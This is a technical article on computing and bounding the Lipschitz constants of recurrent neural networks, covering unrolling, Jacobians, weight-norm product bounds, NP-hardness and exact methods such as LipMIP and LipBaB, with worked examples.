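# Computing and bounding Lipschitz constants of recurrent neural networks

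## What is the Lipschitz constant of a recurrent network?

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one step at a time and carries a vector, its hidden state, from each step to the next. Engineers train such networks to model physical systems and to classify recordings such as electrocardiograms. The Lipschitz constant of the network is the largest factor by which it can amplify a change in its input sequence. If the constant is 3, no change to the input moves the output by more than three times the size of that change. The constant is named after Rudolf Lipschitz, who first wrote down an inequality of this type in 1864 while studying Fourier series, according to *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with a guaranteed constant (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026).

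Researchers can rarely compute the exact Lipschitz constant of a recurrent network, so they bound it from below and above. Comparing the network's outputs on any two different input sequences gives a lower bound, and a proof from the network's weights gives an upper bound.

The upper bound is the one with practical uses. For a classifier that picks the class with the highest score, Brau and colleagues divide the gap between the top two scores by √2 times the Lipschitz constant. No perturbation smaller than the result can change the prediction. With a gap of 1 and a constant of 2, this safe radius is 0.35. If the best available upper bound on the constant is 4, the radius that can be certified for the same network is only 0.18.

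Control engineers need the Lipschitz constant because a learned model is often part of a feedback loop. *BoBDeLaN* (Schulze, Shenoy and colleagues, 2026) uses a recurrent network to estimate a robot arm's load from recent measurements, and passes the estimate to a controller that plans the arm's motion. A bound on the network's constant limits how far sensor noise can shift the estimate, but the guarantee does not cover the stability of the arm itself. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (Wang, Seiler and colleagues, 2026) uses Lipschitz bounds for a network to certify the whole loop of network and machine.

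### The network and its unrolling

The basic recurrent network has two equations:

h_t = φ(W_h h_{t−1} + W_x x_t + b)

y_t = W_out h_t + b_out

Here x_t is the input at step t, h_t the hidden state and y_t the output. The matrices W_h, W_x and W_out and the vectors b and b_out hold the trained weights, which are the same at every step. The activation function φ acts on each entry separately. Common choices are tanh, which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1, and ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Both have slopes between 0 and 1.

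Running a recurrent network for N steps gives the same result as one pass through a feed-forward network with one layer per time step and the same weights in every layer. Converting the network to this form is called unrolling, and N is called the horizon. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation*, Hamelbeck and Schiffer (2025) start by unrolling the network so they can apply tools built for feed-forward networks. Unlike an ordinary deep network, the unrolled network receives a new input at every layer, so a change to the input at step 1 passes through all N layers, while a change at step N passes through only one.

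After unrolling, the network is an ordinary function f from one long vector, the inputs x_1 to x_N stacked on top of each other, to an output vector. Its Lipschitz constant is the smallest L for which

‖f(v) − f(u)‖ ≤ L ‖v − u‖

holds for every pair of input sequences u and v. The bars usually stand for the Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of squares over all entries and all time steps. A change of 1 at each of 100 steps therefore has size 10.

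For a linear function f(x) = Wx + b, the constant is the spectral norm of W, which is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. The spectral norm equals the largest singular value of W and can be far above its largest eigenvalue. *Contraction-Based Methods for Stable Identification and Robust Machine Learning* (Manchester, Revay and Wang, 2021) uses the example of the matrix with rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0), which has eigenvalues 0.5 and 0 but stretches some vectors by a factor of 2.06.

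### The Jacobian

Near any given input sequence, a differentiable recurrent network is approximately linear. The Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to all the inputs, describes this local behaviour. If the set of allowed input sequences is convex (it contains the straight line between any two of its members), the network's Lipschitz constant equals the supremum of the Jacobian's spectral norm over that set. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) gives this result for functions with a single output, where the Jacobian is the gradient.

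The argument for several outputs is the same. Along the straight line from u to v, the total change in the output is the sum of the changes over many small steps. Each of these is at most the supremum of the Jacobian norm times the length of the step, so L cannot exceed the supremum. L also cannot be below it. If the input sequence changes slightly in the direction that the Jacobian there stretches most, the ratio of output change to input change approaches the Jacobian's norm as the change shrinks, and this holds at every input sequence. Only the upper bound uses convexity, because the whole line from u to v has to stay inside the set.

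ReLU has no derivative at its corner at zero. The standard solution is to use Clarke's generalized gradient, which at a corner consists of the limits of the derivatives at smooth points approaching it, together with all averages of those limits. The norm of an average of matrices is never larger than the largest of their norms, so the supremum over the smooth points still gives the Lipschitz constant. In *Validated Computation of Lipschitz Constant of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Guo, Li and Farjudian (2023) use Clarke's gradient to cover both kinds of recurrent network with one method.

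For the network above, the chain rule gives the Jacobian explicitly. Let D_t be the slope matrix at step t, the diagonal matrix whose entries are the slopes of φ at the values that enter it at that step. A small change in x_t moves h_t by D_t W_x times the change. Each later step multiplies the result by W_h and then by that step's slope matrix, and W_out comes last. The block of the Jacobian that links the input at step t to the final output is therefore

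∂y_N/∂x_t = W_out D_N W_h D_{N−1} W_h … W_h D_t W_x

with N − t copies of W_h. For t = N it shrinks to W_out D_N W_x. Placing the N blocks side by side gives the full Jacobian of the final output.

The weights in this product are constant and only the slope matrices depend on the input sequence, so finding the Lipschitz constant means finding the sequence whose slopes make the product largest. The inputs and previous states determine the slopes, so the slopes cannot be chosen freely. For tanh, the slope is 1 at zero, 0.42 at one and 0.07 at two. The bias b_out does not appear in the product, and b affects it only by shifting the point at which φ is evaluated.

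### A network with one number as its state

The smallest useful example has a single number as its state and no activation function:

h_t = 0.9 h_{t−1} + x_t, y_t = h_t, with h_0 fixed

A change in x_t reaches the output at step N multiplied by 0.9^(N−t). The Jacobian of the final output is the row of numbers 0.9^(N−1), …, 0.9, 1, and the spectral norm of a single row is its Euclidean length. So the final-output constant, the Lipschitz constant from the whole input sequence to the last output, is

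√(1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … + 0.81^(N−1))

which tends to 1/√0.19, about 2.29, as N grows. The worst perturbation has the same shape as the row: largest at the last step and fading by a tenth for each step further back.

The whole-sequence constant, which measures changes in the full sequence of outputs rather than only the last, tends to 10 as the sequence gets longer. It cannot exceed 10 because the output change is a sum of delayed copies of the input change, weighted by 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on. No delayed copy is larger than the original, and the weights add up to 10. The limit is also no less than 10, because adding the same small amount to every input makes the output change climb towards ten times that amount and stay there, so the ratio approaches 10 over a long sequence.

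The same network, then, has a constant of 2.29 or of 10, and both numbers are correct. At shorter horizons the values are these:

| Horizon N | Final output, h_0 fixed | Final output, h_0 counted as an input | Whole sequence, h_0 fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.35 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 2.15 | 2.18 | 4.74 |
| 100 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 9.65 |
| Limit | 2.29 | 2.29 | 10 |

For a linear network with one output, control theory calls the final-output limit the H2 norm and the whole-sequence limit the H∞ norm. Pauli, Berberich and Allgöwer (2022), in *Robustness analysis and training of recurrent neural networks using dissipativity theory*, use two measures of this kind for recurrent networks, H2 performance and the ℓ2 gain.

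Adding tanh, so that h_t = tanh(0.9 h_{t−1} + x_t), changes none of the numbers for fixed h_0. If h_0 and all the inputs are zero, every value that enters tanh is zero, so every slope is 1 and the Jacobian is the same as the linear network's. If h_0 is some other fixed number, setting x_1 = −0.9 h_0 brings the state to zero after one step. Any other input sequence gives slopes of at most 1, and since all the weights here are positive, smaller slopes can only shrink the Jacobian's entries and therefore its norm. The argument that smaller slopes can only shrink the norm fails in a larger network with weights of both signs, because a smaller slope can reduce one of two effects that would otherwise cancel.

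### Why published constants are hard to compare

Much of the literature divides by whether the Lipschitz bound covers the final output or the whole output sequence. Hamelbeck and Schiffer bound the final output. Revay, Wang and Manchester (2020), in *A Convex Parameterization of Robust Recurrent Neural Networks*, bound the whole sequence, with a single bound that holds for every sequence length. Such a bound is called an incremental ℓ2 gain. It is incremental because it compares two arbitrary input sequences. A plain gain only limits the size of the output by the size of the input, so a function can satisfy it everywhere and still change steeply between two nearby inputs. *React to Surprises* (2025), a work on neural feedback control, uses "Lipschitz bound" and "incremental ℓ2-gain bound" interchangeably and counts finite plain gain among the weaker notions.

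Conventions also differ on whether an error in the initial state h_0 counts as part of the input change. Hamelbeck and Schiffer count it by stacking h_0 with the inputs. This adds columns to the Jacobian, which can raise the constant but never lower it. Counting h_0 can also make the constant fall, rather than rise, as the horizon grows. For example, if the input to the earlier scalar network is multiplied by 0.1, the final-output constant with h_0 fixed rises from 0.1 at one step towards 0.23. With h_0 counted, it falls from 0.91 towards the same 0.23, because a starting error has a large effect after one step and almost none after fifty. The average estimates for the networks that Hamelbeck and Schiffer trained also fall, levelling off after about ten steps. The values at short horizons are the relevant ones for a controller that restarts its model at every planning step.

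Revay and colleagues handle the initial state differently. Their inequality is

(output change)² ≤ γ² (input change)² + d(a, b)

where a and b are the two initial states and d(a, b) is zero when they agree. Hamelbeck and Schiffer write that this framework leaves initialization out of account. That is true of the number γ, but the inequality as a whole does cover it, through the extra term. Even the letter γ needs care. In the definition that Wang and colleagues use, γ multiplies the squared input change directly and the gain is √γ, so a γ of 4 there means the same as a γ of 2 in the inequality above.

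The constant for a finite horizon may be a poor guide to the constant for longer ones. If the factor 0.9 in the scalar network becomes 1.1, the final-output constant is 5.2 at ten steps and about 30,000 at a hundred, and no finite bound holds for all horizons. For a fixed initial state, the whole-sequence constant never decreases as the horizon grows. If we extend the worst pair of sequences for N steps with the same further inputs, the input difference stays the same size and the output difference cannot shrink.

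The constant also depends on whether it covers every input sequence (a global constant) or only a region of them (a local constant). Lim, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Noisy Recurrent Neural Networks*, take their suprema over the convex hull of the data, the smallest convex set that contains it. Guo and colleagues search a given input domain for the part where the network is least robust. A local constant can be much smaller than the global one. If the inputs of the scalar tanh network always lie between 2 and 3, tanh is nearly flat at every step, and over long horizons the final-output constant drops from 2.29 to about 0.012. If the region includes the zero sequence, however, this network's local constant equals its global one.

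Finally, the constant depends on the norm used to measure the input change. For the same linear scalar network, with the final output and a long horizon, the constant is 10 if the norm is the largest absolute entry, because an attacker can change the input by the full amount at every step. If the norm is the sum of the absolute entries, the constant is 1, because a limited total has the most effect when it is all applied at the last step. The Euclidean norm gives 2.29. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, report separate results for the largest-entry and sum norms for this reason. A bound can be converted from one norm to another, but it may become much looser. Moving from the Euclidean norm to the largest-entry norm can multiply it by the square root of the number of input entries, which grows with the horizon. The constant also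 depends on the units. Schulze and colleagues divide each measurement channel by its standard deviation in the training data before they apply their bound, so their gain refers to noise measured in standard deviations rather than in radians or newton-metres.

### Does the whole-sequence constant understate sensitivity?

In an appendix, Hamelbeck and Schiffer justify their choice of the final output by arguing that the whole-sequence definition can underestimate how sensitive a network is. In their two-step example, the inputs change by 4 and then 3, and the outputs change by 5 and then 0. The whole-sequence ratio is 5/5 = 1, while the ratio for the first step alone is 5/4 = 1.25. The whole-sequence ratio is lower because the second input change increases the denominator, even though it cannot affect the first output.

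The arithmetic is right, but it concerns a single pair of input sequences, and the Lipschitz constant is a supremum over all pairs. If the first input still changes by 4 but the second does not change, the first output still changes by 5, because it cannot depend on the second input. The whole-sequence ratio is then at least 5/4, however much the second output changes.

The same step works for any two input sequences of length t. Extending both to length N with identical inputs doesn't change the size of the input change, and the output change over the whole sequence is at least as large as the change at step t alone. So the whole-sequence constant for horizon N is at least as large as the final-output constant for any t up to N, provided that both use the same norm and treat h_0 in the same way.

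The dilution affects estimates of the constant from random pairs, because random perturbations nearly always include late changes that have had little time to take effect. Final-output constants are preferable for bounding the error in one particular prediction. For the scalar network, 2.29 is the exact bound on that error, and 10 is valid but needlessly large.

To cover a whole run, Hamelbeck and Schiffer compute a bound for each length from 1 to N and keep the largest. This bounds the change in each output, but not the whole-sequence constant, which measures all the output changes together. Luo and colleagues prove a rule for stacked outputs, which implies that the square of the whole-sequence constant is at most the sum of the squares of the N final-output constants. The whole-sequence constant therefore lies between the largest final-output constant and √N times that constant. For the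 scalar network at ten steps, this range is 2.15 to 6.80, and the actual value is 4.74.

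## What does multiplying the weight norms give, and why is it loose?

The simplest certified upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of a feed-forward network is the product of the spectral norms of its weight matrices. Two matrices applied in turn cannot stretch a vector by more than the product of their norms, so the bound holds if the activation functions never have a slope steeper than 1. Luo and colleagues derive it from the rule for composed functions, and *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes it as arguably the most popular bound for large networks.

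A recurrent network needs one more step, because a new input arrives at every layer of the unrolled network. Let a be the spectral norm of W_h. The Jacobian block for the input at step t contains W_out, W_x, N − t copies of W_h and several slope matrices, whose norms are at most 1. The norm of the block is therefore at most

‖W_out‖ a^(N−t) ‖W_x‖

If the initial state h_0 counts as an input, its block has N factors of W_h and none of W_x, so the block's norm is at most ‖W_out‖ a^N.

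The total effect of an input change is the sum of the blocks' effects. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this sum is no larger than the square root of the sum of the squared block norms, times the Euclidean size of the whole input change. The final-output constant is therefore at most

‖W_out‖ √( ‖W_x‖² (1 + a² + a⁴ + … + a^(2N−2)) + a^(2N) )

The last term disappears if h_0 is fixed. If ‖W_out‖ and ‖W_x‖ are also 1, the formula gives the exact constants of the scalar network in the previous section, which are about 2.29 for a = 0.9 at long horizons and about 30,000 for a = 1.1 at N = 100. For a = 1 it gives √N. For any a < 1, the bound approaches ‖W_out‖ ‖W_x‖ / √(1 − a²) as N grows.

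The formula is also exact for a tanh network with no bias if W_h is the scalar a times a rotation matrix, W_x and W_out are identity matrices, and h_0 is zero. When every input is zero, every tanh slope is then 1, and each block scales all directions equally.

For the whole-sequence constant, the powers of a add up without being squared, which gives ‖W_out‖ ‖W_x‖ / (1 − a) when a is below 1. *Training Input-Output Recurrent Neural Networks through Spectral Methods* (2016) divides this bound by the sequence length because its derivation averages over positions. The result is not an upper bound under the usual Euclidean norm. For the scalar linear network with a = 0.9, it would be 0.1 at 100 steps, but a change in the last input changes the last output by the same amount, so the constant is at least 1.

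*Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (Scaman and Virmaux, 2018) automates this kind of calculation with AutoLip, an algorithm that passes a bound forward through every operation of a program. AutoLip treats the whole sequence as one input to the recurrent equations and adds the contributions of x_t and h_{t−1} at each step. For a = 0.9 its bound reaches 10 rather than 2.29, because the calculation allows the full input change at every step, although the steps have to share it.

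Programs usually compute a spectral norm by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose. The estimate approaches the norm from below, so stopping early can give a bound that is slightly too small to be valid.

### Sources of looseness

The product is exact only if each layer maps the direction it stretches most onto the direction the next layer stretches most. W_h stretches one input direction, v, by the full factor a and maps it to an output direction, u. If u differs from v, the next copy of W_h generally stretches u by less than a. The slope matrix between them can do little to turn u towards v, since it can only shrink individual entries.

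Scaman and Virmaux calculate how loose the product is when each layer has one dominant singular value and random directions. In high dimensions, even the best choice of activation slopes preserves only 1/π of the stretch at each activation layer. A network with five weight matrices has four activation layers between them, so the product is too large by a factor of π⁴, or about 100.

A recurrent network pairs the same u and v at every step, so the same loss recurs. If W_h has only one nonzero singular value, each further step multiplies the effect of an old input by at most a/π for random directions, not by a. That effect therefore fades even with a = 3, while the product bound triples at every step. If W_h is symmetric, u = v or u = −v, and only the slopes can keep repeated steps from reaching the full factor a.

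The derivation also replaces every slope matrix by its largest possible norm. For tanh, all slopes equal 1 only when every value entering the activation function is zero. If the network has more hidden units than inputs and nonzero biases, there may be no input sequence that makes all these values zero.

*The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (Kuang, Xu et al., 2026) gives an extreme case in which y = ReLU(1000x) and z = ReLU(−1000y). The product of the norms is a million, but z is always zero because y is never negative. Another example in the paper is a layer of d ReLU units whose outputs enter the next layer with alternating signs. The true constant is 0 if all the biases are equal, because the units cancel, and d/2 if the biases alternate between 1 and −1. The product bound is d in both cases because it doesn't depend on the biases.

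Even without knowing the biases, we can get a tighter bound by using the fact that tanh and ReLU never slope downwards. For example, the network tanh(3x) − tanh(2x) has two hidden units, and the spectral norms of its weight matrices multiply to 5.1. Allowing each tanh slope to take any value between 0 and 1 gives a bound of 3, while the true Lipschitz constant is 1. Semidefinite programs, covered in a later section, use this restriction on the slopes.

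In 2018, Scaman and Virmaux measured how loose the product of weight norms is on ReLU networks with two inputs and 20 units per layer, which are small enough for a grid search to come close to the true constant. With four layers, the product was 33 and the grid search found 6.6. With ten layers, the product was 19,248 and the grid search found 17.

More recent results from Kuang and colleagues suggest that some of the excess comes from how the weights are scaled. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the function unchanged, but it can change the product of the weight norms. On a three-layer network for classifying handwritten digits, the product was 26.78. Choosing the best scale for each unit lowered it to 21.94 in 31 seconds. A semidefinite method gave a bound of 17.88 in just under five minutes, so rescaling alone achieved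 more than half of that reduction.

### A network that forgets after two steps

The smallest example of the problem in a recurrent network has two hidden units. Let W_h have rows (0, 2) and (0, 0), let W_x and W_out be identity matrices, and use tanh with no bias. The two entries of the hidden state are then

h_t[1] = tanh(2 h_{t−1}[2] + x_t[1])

h_t[2] = tanh(x_t[2])

The second entry depends only on the current input, and the first depends only on the current input and the one before. Older inputs have no effect, which appears in the Jacobian as W_h D W_h = 0 for every slope matrix D.

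At the zero sequence all slopes are 1, and the only nonzero blocks are the identity and W_h. Adding each block times its transpose gives the diagonal matrix with entries 5 and 1, so the Jacobian's spectral norm is √5. Smaller slopes can only reduce both diagonal entries. The final-output constant with h_0 counted is therefore exactly √5, about 2.24, at every horizon. The spectral norm of W_h is 2, however, and the product formula doubles with almost every step:

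| Horizon N | Exact constant | Product formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.24 | 2.24 |
| 2 | 2.24 | 4.58 |
| 5 | 2.24 | 36.9 |
| 10 | 2.24 | 1,182 |
| 100 | 2.24 | 1.5 × 10³⁰ |

Measuring the two entries of the hidden state in different units, with a weighted norm, would repair this example.

Another remedy keeps the ordinary norm but multiplies some of the weight matrices together before taking norms. Pintore and Després (2024), in *Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, attribute it to Combettes and Pesquet and prove that the resulting bound is never larger than the plain product of norms. They write each slope matrix as D = (I + Z)/2, where I is the identity and Z is diagonal with entries between −1 and 1. Expanding the product gives a sum of terms, and wherever I appears in a term, the weight matrices on either side of it are multiplied directly.

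Here two neighbouring copies of W_h multiply to zero, so the only term left is the one with Z between every two successive copies. For a block with k copies of W_h, that term contributes at most 2^k / 2^(k−1) = 2. At N = 10, the bound falls from 1,182 to 6.4. It is still not exact, because it uses 2 for blocks that are actually zero. It grows roughly as the square root of the horizon.

### Row sums and column sums

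Other norms are faster to compute. If a vector's size is its largest absolute entry, the matrix norm is the largest row sum of absolute values. If it is the sum of the absolute entries, the matrix norm is the largest column sum of absolute values. In *Incremental stability in p=1 and p=∞*, Kuang and Lin (2026) report that computing these norms for a matrix of width d takes about d² operations, compared with d³ for the spectral norm and roughly d^3.5 for semidefinite programming. They use such bounds to train continuous-time networks whose trajectories cannot move apart.

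As in the scalar network, the choice of norm changes how the powers of a combine. With row sums they add up:

‖W_out‖ ( ‖W_x‖ (1 + a + … + a^(N−1)) + a^N )

where all norms, including a, are now row sums. With column sums only the largest block counts, so if a is at most 1 and h_0 is fixed, the bound is simply ‖W_out‖ ‖W_x‖.

The bound stays loose with norms that are easier to compute. In the two-unit example, the row-sum formula gives 2,047 at N = 10, while the exact constant in that norm is 3. Pintore and Després give a better method that takes little extra computation. They replace every weight by its absolute value, multiply the matrices, and take the norm of the product. The result is an upper bound because each entry of the Jacobian is a sum over paths through the network, and slopes between 0 and 1 cannot enlarge any path's contribution. For the two-unit example, this method gives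 exactly 3 at every horizon of the unrolled network.

The method ignores cancellation between positive and negative weights. Its bound is still never worse than the product of norms when the norm is the maximum absolute row or column sum, but it can be worse with the spectral norm. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (−1, 1) has spectral norm √2, and taking the absolute value of each entry raises the norm to 2. After ten multiplications, the product of norms gives a bound of 32, while the method gives 1,024.

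### Training with the product bound

Penalising the bound during training can make it tighter. Kuang and colleagues add the product of the norms to the training loss, multiplied by a coefficient that rises when the product is above a target and falls when it is below. A large network can usually represent nearly the same function with many different sets of weights, and the penalty steers training towards those with a small product. For a deep linear network that computes the identity, they prove that the product equals the true Lipschitz constant of 1 exactly when each matrix stretches all directions equally.

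They also replace ReLU with a pair of functions, cosine and sine, whose combined Jacobian preserves the length of every vector. They compared this network on handwritten digits with four architectures built on semidefinite bounds and a ReLU network trained with the same penalty. The cosine–sine network had the lowest training loss at seven of ten target constants between 10 and 100. At a target of 10, the ReLU network's loss was six times as high. The practical benefit was small, since every method had a test accuracy between 98.05% and 98.79%.

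These networks are feed-forward. A recurrent network has less freedom to adjust because every step uses the same W_h, so training cannot shrink one layer and compensate in the next. Keeping a below 1 also limits memory. With a = 0.9, at most 0.5% of a change in the hidden state remains after 50 steps.

Hamelbeck and Schiffer constrain a recurrent network in this way by adding a penalty that rises steeply once the spectral norm of W_h exceeds 1, and they don't stop training until the norm is below 1. This guarantees a finite constant at every horizon, but the bound may not be small. With the other norms equal to 1 and h_0 fixed, its long-horizon limit is 7.1 for a = 0.99 and 22.4 for a = 0.999. The two-unit example with a = 2 shows that the condition is also not necessary.

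### Do weight norms of 1 give a constant of 1?

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Input Convex Lipschitz Recurrent Neural Networks for Robust and Efficient Process Modeling*, propose a recurrent network with ReLU activations and non-negative weight matrices whose spectral norms are at most 1. They state that the Lipschitz constant of its output is then at most 1, but whether this is true depends on what counts as the input.

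Their main theorem refers to x_t, the input at the same time step as the output. If the previous state is held fixed, a change in x_t passes through W_x and W_out once each, so the Lipschitz constant is at most 1. But their proof unrolls the network back to x_1 and h_0, which suggests a bound for the whole input sequence. No such bound holds in the Euclidean norm they use.

A single ReLU unit with all weights equal to 1 is a counterexample. While its inputs are positive, it simply adds them up:

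h_N = h_0 + x_1 + x_2 + … + x_N

Raising every input by 0.01 raises the output by 0.01N, while the Euclidean size of the input change is 0.01√N, so the ratio is √N. The product formula's upper bound for a = 1 is also √N, so the constant is exactly √N when h_0 is fixed. At a horizon of 100 the constant is 10, and a robustness certificate computed with a constant of 1 would overstate the safe radius tenfold.

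The error is in a single-step lemma, which bounds the Lipschitz constant of the map from x_t and h_{t−1} to h_t by the larger of the two weight norms. If both weights are 1 and both inputs rise by 1, the output rises by 2 while the joint input change has Euclidean size √2, so the ratio is √2, above the lemma's bound of 1. The lemma would hold if the size of the joint change were the sum of the sizes of its two parts, and the claim for the whole sequence would hold if the changes at all steps were summed in the same way.

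The implementation divides each weight matrix by its spectral norm plus a small number such as 0.001, which keeps the norms just below 1. This barely helps. With all three weights at 0.999, the summing unit still has a Lipschitz constant of about 9.5 at 100 steps. The paper also recommends scaling inputs to the range from 0 to 1, and the unit adds up inputs in that range.

In experiments on a simulated chemical reactor, the estimated constants were between 0.71 and 0.82 for networks of five sizes. These estimates come from random pairs of inputs, so they are lower bounds and cannot confirm that the true constants are below 1. An input convex network without the norm constraint also had estimates below 1 at the three smallest sizes.

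The stricter condition that ‖W_x‖² + ‖W_h‖² ≤ 1 and ‖W_out‖ ≤ 1 guarantees a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 for the whole sequence, even when h_0 is counted as an input. For example, if ‖W_h‖ is 0.9, ‖W_x‖ can be at most about 0.44.

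## Can the constant be computed exactly?

The constant can be computed exactly for small networks, but the running time of every known general method grows exponentially with the size of the network. Scaman and Virmaux proved that the problem is NP-hard even for ReLU networks with only two weight matrices. An algorithm that solved it in polynomial time could therefore be used to solve every problem in NP in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists.

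Scaman and Virmaux prove that computing the constant exactly is NP-hard, using a network that adds up its hidden units. Its gradient is the sum of the rows of the first weight matrix whose ReLU units are on, so its Lipschitz constant is the length of the longest vector that can be made by adding up some of the rows. With the rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0.5), leaving out the first gives the greatest length, 1.80. With n rows there are 2^n subsets. The squared length is a convex quadratic function of the ReLU slopes, which each lie between 0 and 1, and maximising such a function over a cube is a known NP-hard problem. Scaman and Virmaux show how to turn any instance of that problem into a network of this kind.

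Two-layer networks are a special case of recurrent networks. If W_h = 0, the final output depends only on the last input, through W_x, one activation layer and W_out. The final-output constant is then that of a two-layer network, for any horizon. A fast exact algorithm for all recurrent networks would therefore also work for two-layer networks. The same reduction works for tanh, because its slope can equal 1 and come arbitrarily close to 0.

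Approximating the constant is hard too. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* shows that, for the largest-entry and sum norms, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an estimate within a factor that grows almost in proportion to the size of the network, under the standard assumption known as the exponential time hypothesis. Switching to the Euclidean norm changes the constant by at most a factor of the square root of the number of inputs, so no such algorithm can guarantee a factor much better than the square root of the network's size for that norm.

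These results describe how the required computation grows in the worst case. They don't imply that the constant is hard to compute for any particular network, and the previous sections include several constants found by hand.

### Counting the slope patterns

A ReLU unit is either on, with slope 1, or off, with slope 0. A network with n units run for N steps therefore has up to 2^(nN) patterns of slopes. For 10 units and 20 steps that is about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰. A computer that checked a billion patterns per second would need about 5 × 10⁴³ years.

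For tanh the slopes vary continuously, but checking on/off patterns is still enough to find the maximum over all slope matrices. If we change one slope and hold the others fixed, the Jacobian changes linearly, so its norm is a convex function of that slope and reaches its maximum when the slope is 0 or 1.

Scaman and Virmaux avoid the full count with SeqLip. They split each weight matrix into a rotation, a stretch and another rotation, and assign half of the stretch to each neighbouring activation layer. The Jacobian then becomes a product of factors that each contain one slope matrix. SeqLip maximises each factor's norm separately and multiplies the maxima to get an upper bound. For the ten-layer network in their 2018 experiments, the bound was 2,463, about an eighth of the product of weight norms but still far above the grid search's result.

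In a recurrent network, the factor between two copies of W_h is the same at every step, so it needs maximising only once. With 10 units, that means trying 1,024 patterns, whatever the horizon. For the two-unit network that forgets after two steps, the factor is zero, and the resulting bound equals the true constant, √5. Trying every pattern is practical up to about 20 units per layer. Beyond that, Scaman and Virmaux use gradient ascent, which can miss the maximum, so the result is no longer a certified bound. The error from gradient ascent was at most 1% in the cases they could check.

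### Which patterns can the inputs produce?

Maximising over all slope matrices gives the true constant if input sequences can produce the maximising slopes or come arbitrarily close to them. This is guaranteed if the inputs are unrestricted and W_x has full row rank (linearly independent rows). We can then choose x_t to give W_h h_{t−1} + W_x x_t + b any value, whatever the previous state, and so set every slope at every step.

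Full row rank requires at least as many inputs as hidden units, and most recurrent networks have far fewer. Some patterns are then usually unreachable, and the maximum is only an upper bound. It can be a very poor one. Consider a network with one input and two ReLU units:

h_t[1] = ReLU(z_t), h_t[2] = ReLU(−z_t)

z_t = 0.9 h_{t−1}[1] − 0.9 h_{t−1}[2] + x_t

y_t = h_t[1] − h_t[2]

Since ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, this network computes the same function as the linear scalar network from the first section. With h_0 fixed at zero, its final-output constant at 20 steps is 2.28. The two units are never on together, because one receives the negative of what the other receives. A search over all slope matrices does not enforce this constraint. Its maximum is about 170,000, reached with both units on at every step, so that each step multiplies the effect of old inputs by 1.8 instead of 0.9.

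Ruling out unreachable patterns still leaves an unmanageable number. With one input and 10 units, the first step allows at most 11 of the 1,024 patterns, because 10 thresholds divide a line into at most 11 intervals. At step t, the thresholds divide a t-dimensional space, so the limit rises with t, and from the tenth step onwards all 1,024 patterns may be possible. Multiplying the limits for 20 steps gives an upper bound of about 3 × 10⁵⁵ patterns for the whole sequence.

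The new input at each step also allows activation patterns that are impossible in a feed-forward network with the same weights. The earlier example, with y = ReLU(1000x) and z = ReLU(−1000y), had a Lipschitz constant of zero. A recurrent unit with W_x = 1000 and W_h = −1000 has the same weights, but a large enough x_2 makes it active at the second step whatever its value after the first. Changing x_1 can then move the output a million times as far.

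### Exact methods for ReLU networks

Exact methods try to rule out most on/off patterns without checking each one. LipMIP, the algorithm in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, writes the problem as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each unit gets a variable that is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. Linear inequalities encode the forward pass, which links these variables to the input, and the backward pass, which links them to the gradient. A standard solver then maximises the norm of the gradient.

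The encoding needs limits on every intermediate value, so the input region has to be bounded. It also needs a norm that linear constraints can express, which is why LipMIP handles the largest-entry and sum norms but not the Euclidean one. If the solver stops early, its current upper bound is still valid.

In the 2020 experiments, LipMIP took 69 seconds on average for networks with 60 hidden units that classified handwritten digits as ones or sevens, and 39 seconds for networks with 70 hidden units trained on synthetic data. The times varied by about as much as their averages. The exact values made it possible to measure the error of methods that need less computation. The product of weight norms was 213% too high for the digit networks and 997% too high for the networks trained on synthetic data.

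*LipBaB* (Bhowmick, D'Souza and Raghavan, 2021) uses branch and bound instead, which also works for the Euclidean norm. The algorithm finds which units are always on or always off in the input region and marks the rest as undecided. It bounds the Jacobian by letting each undecided unit's slope lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Then it repeatedly takes the part of the region with the highest bound and splits it in two, so that one undecided unit is on in one part and off in the other. When the part with the highest bound has no undecided units left, the network is linear there, and the norm of its Jacobian is the exact constant.

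For a network with 10 inputs and three layers of 30 units, the algorithm computed a first bound of 139.8 in 0.2 seconds. After 19 seconds it had lowered the bound to 30.7, which was guaranteed to be within a factor of two of the exact value. Computing the exact value, 19.5, took 79 seconds. If the region contains p linear pieces, the algorithm creates at most 2p − 1 subproblems, but p can grow exponentially with the number of units.

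Both papers test only feed-forward networks. Unrolling a recurrent network with 10 units for 20 steps gives 200 units, more than twice as many as in the largest network LipBaB solved. Unrolling one with 50 units for 100 steps gives 5,000. Each additional step multiplies the number of possible patterns by 2^n.

LipBaB also makes its cuts in an order that suits recurrent networks poorly. It can cut on a unit only after every unit in the earlier layers is decided, so it must finish each time step before starting the next. But D_1 appears only in the Jacobian blocks for x_1 and h_0, while D_N appears in every block. In a network where earlier inputs gradually lose influence, LipBaB would therefore make its first cuts on the slopes that matter least.

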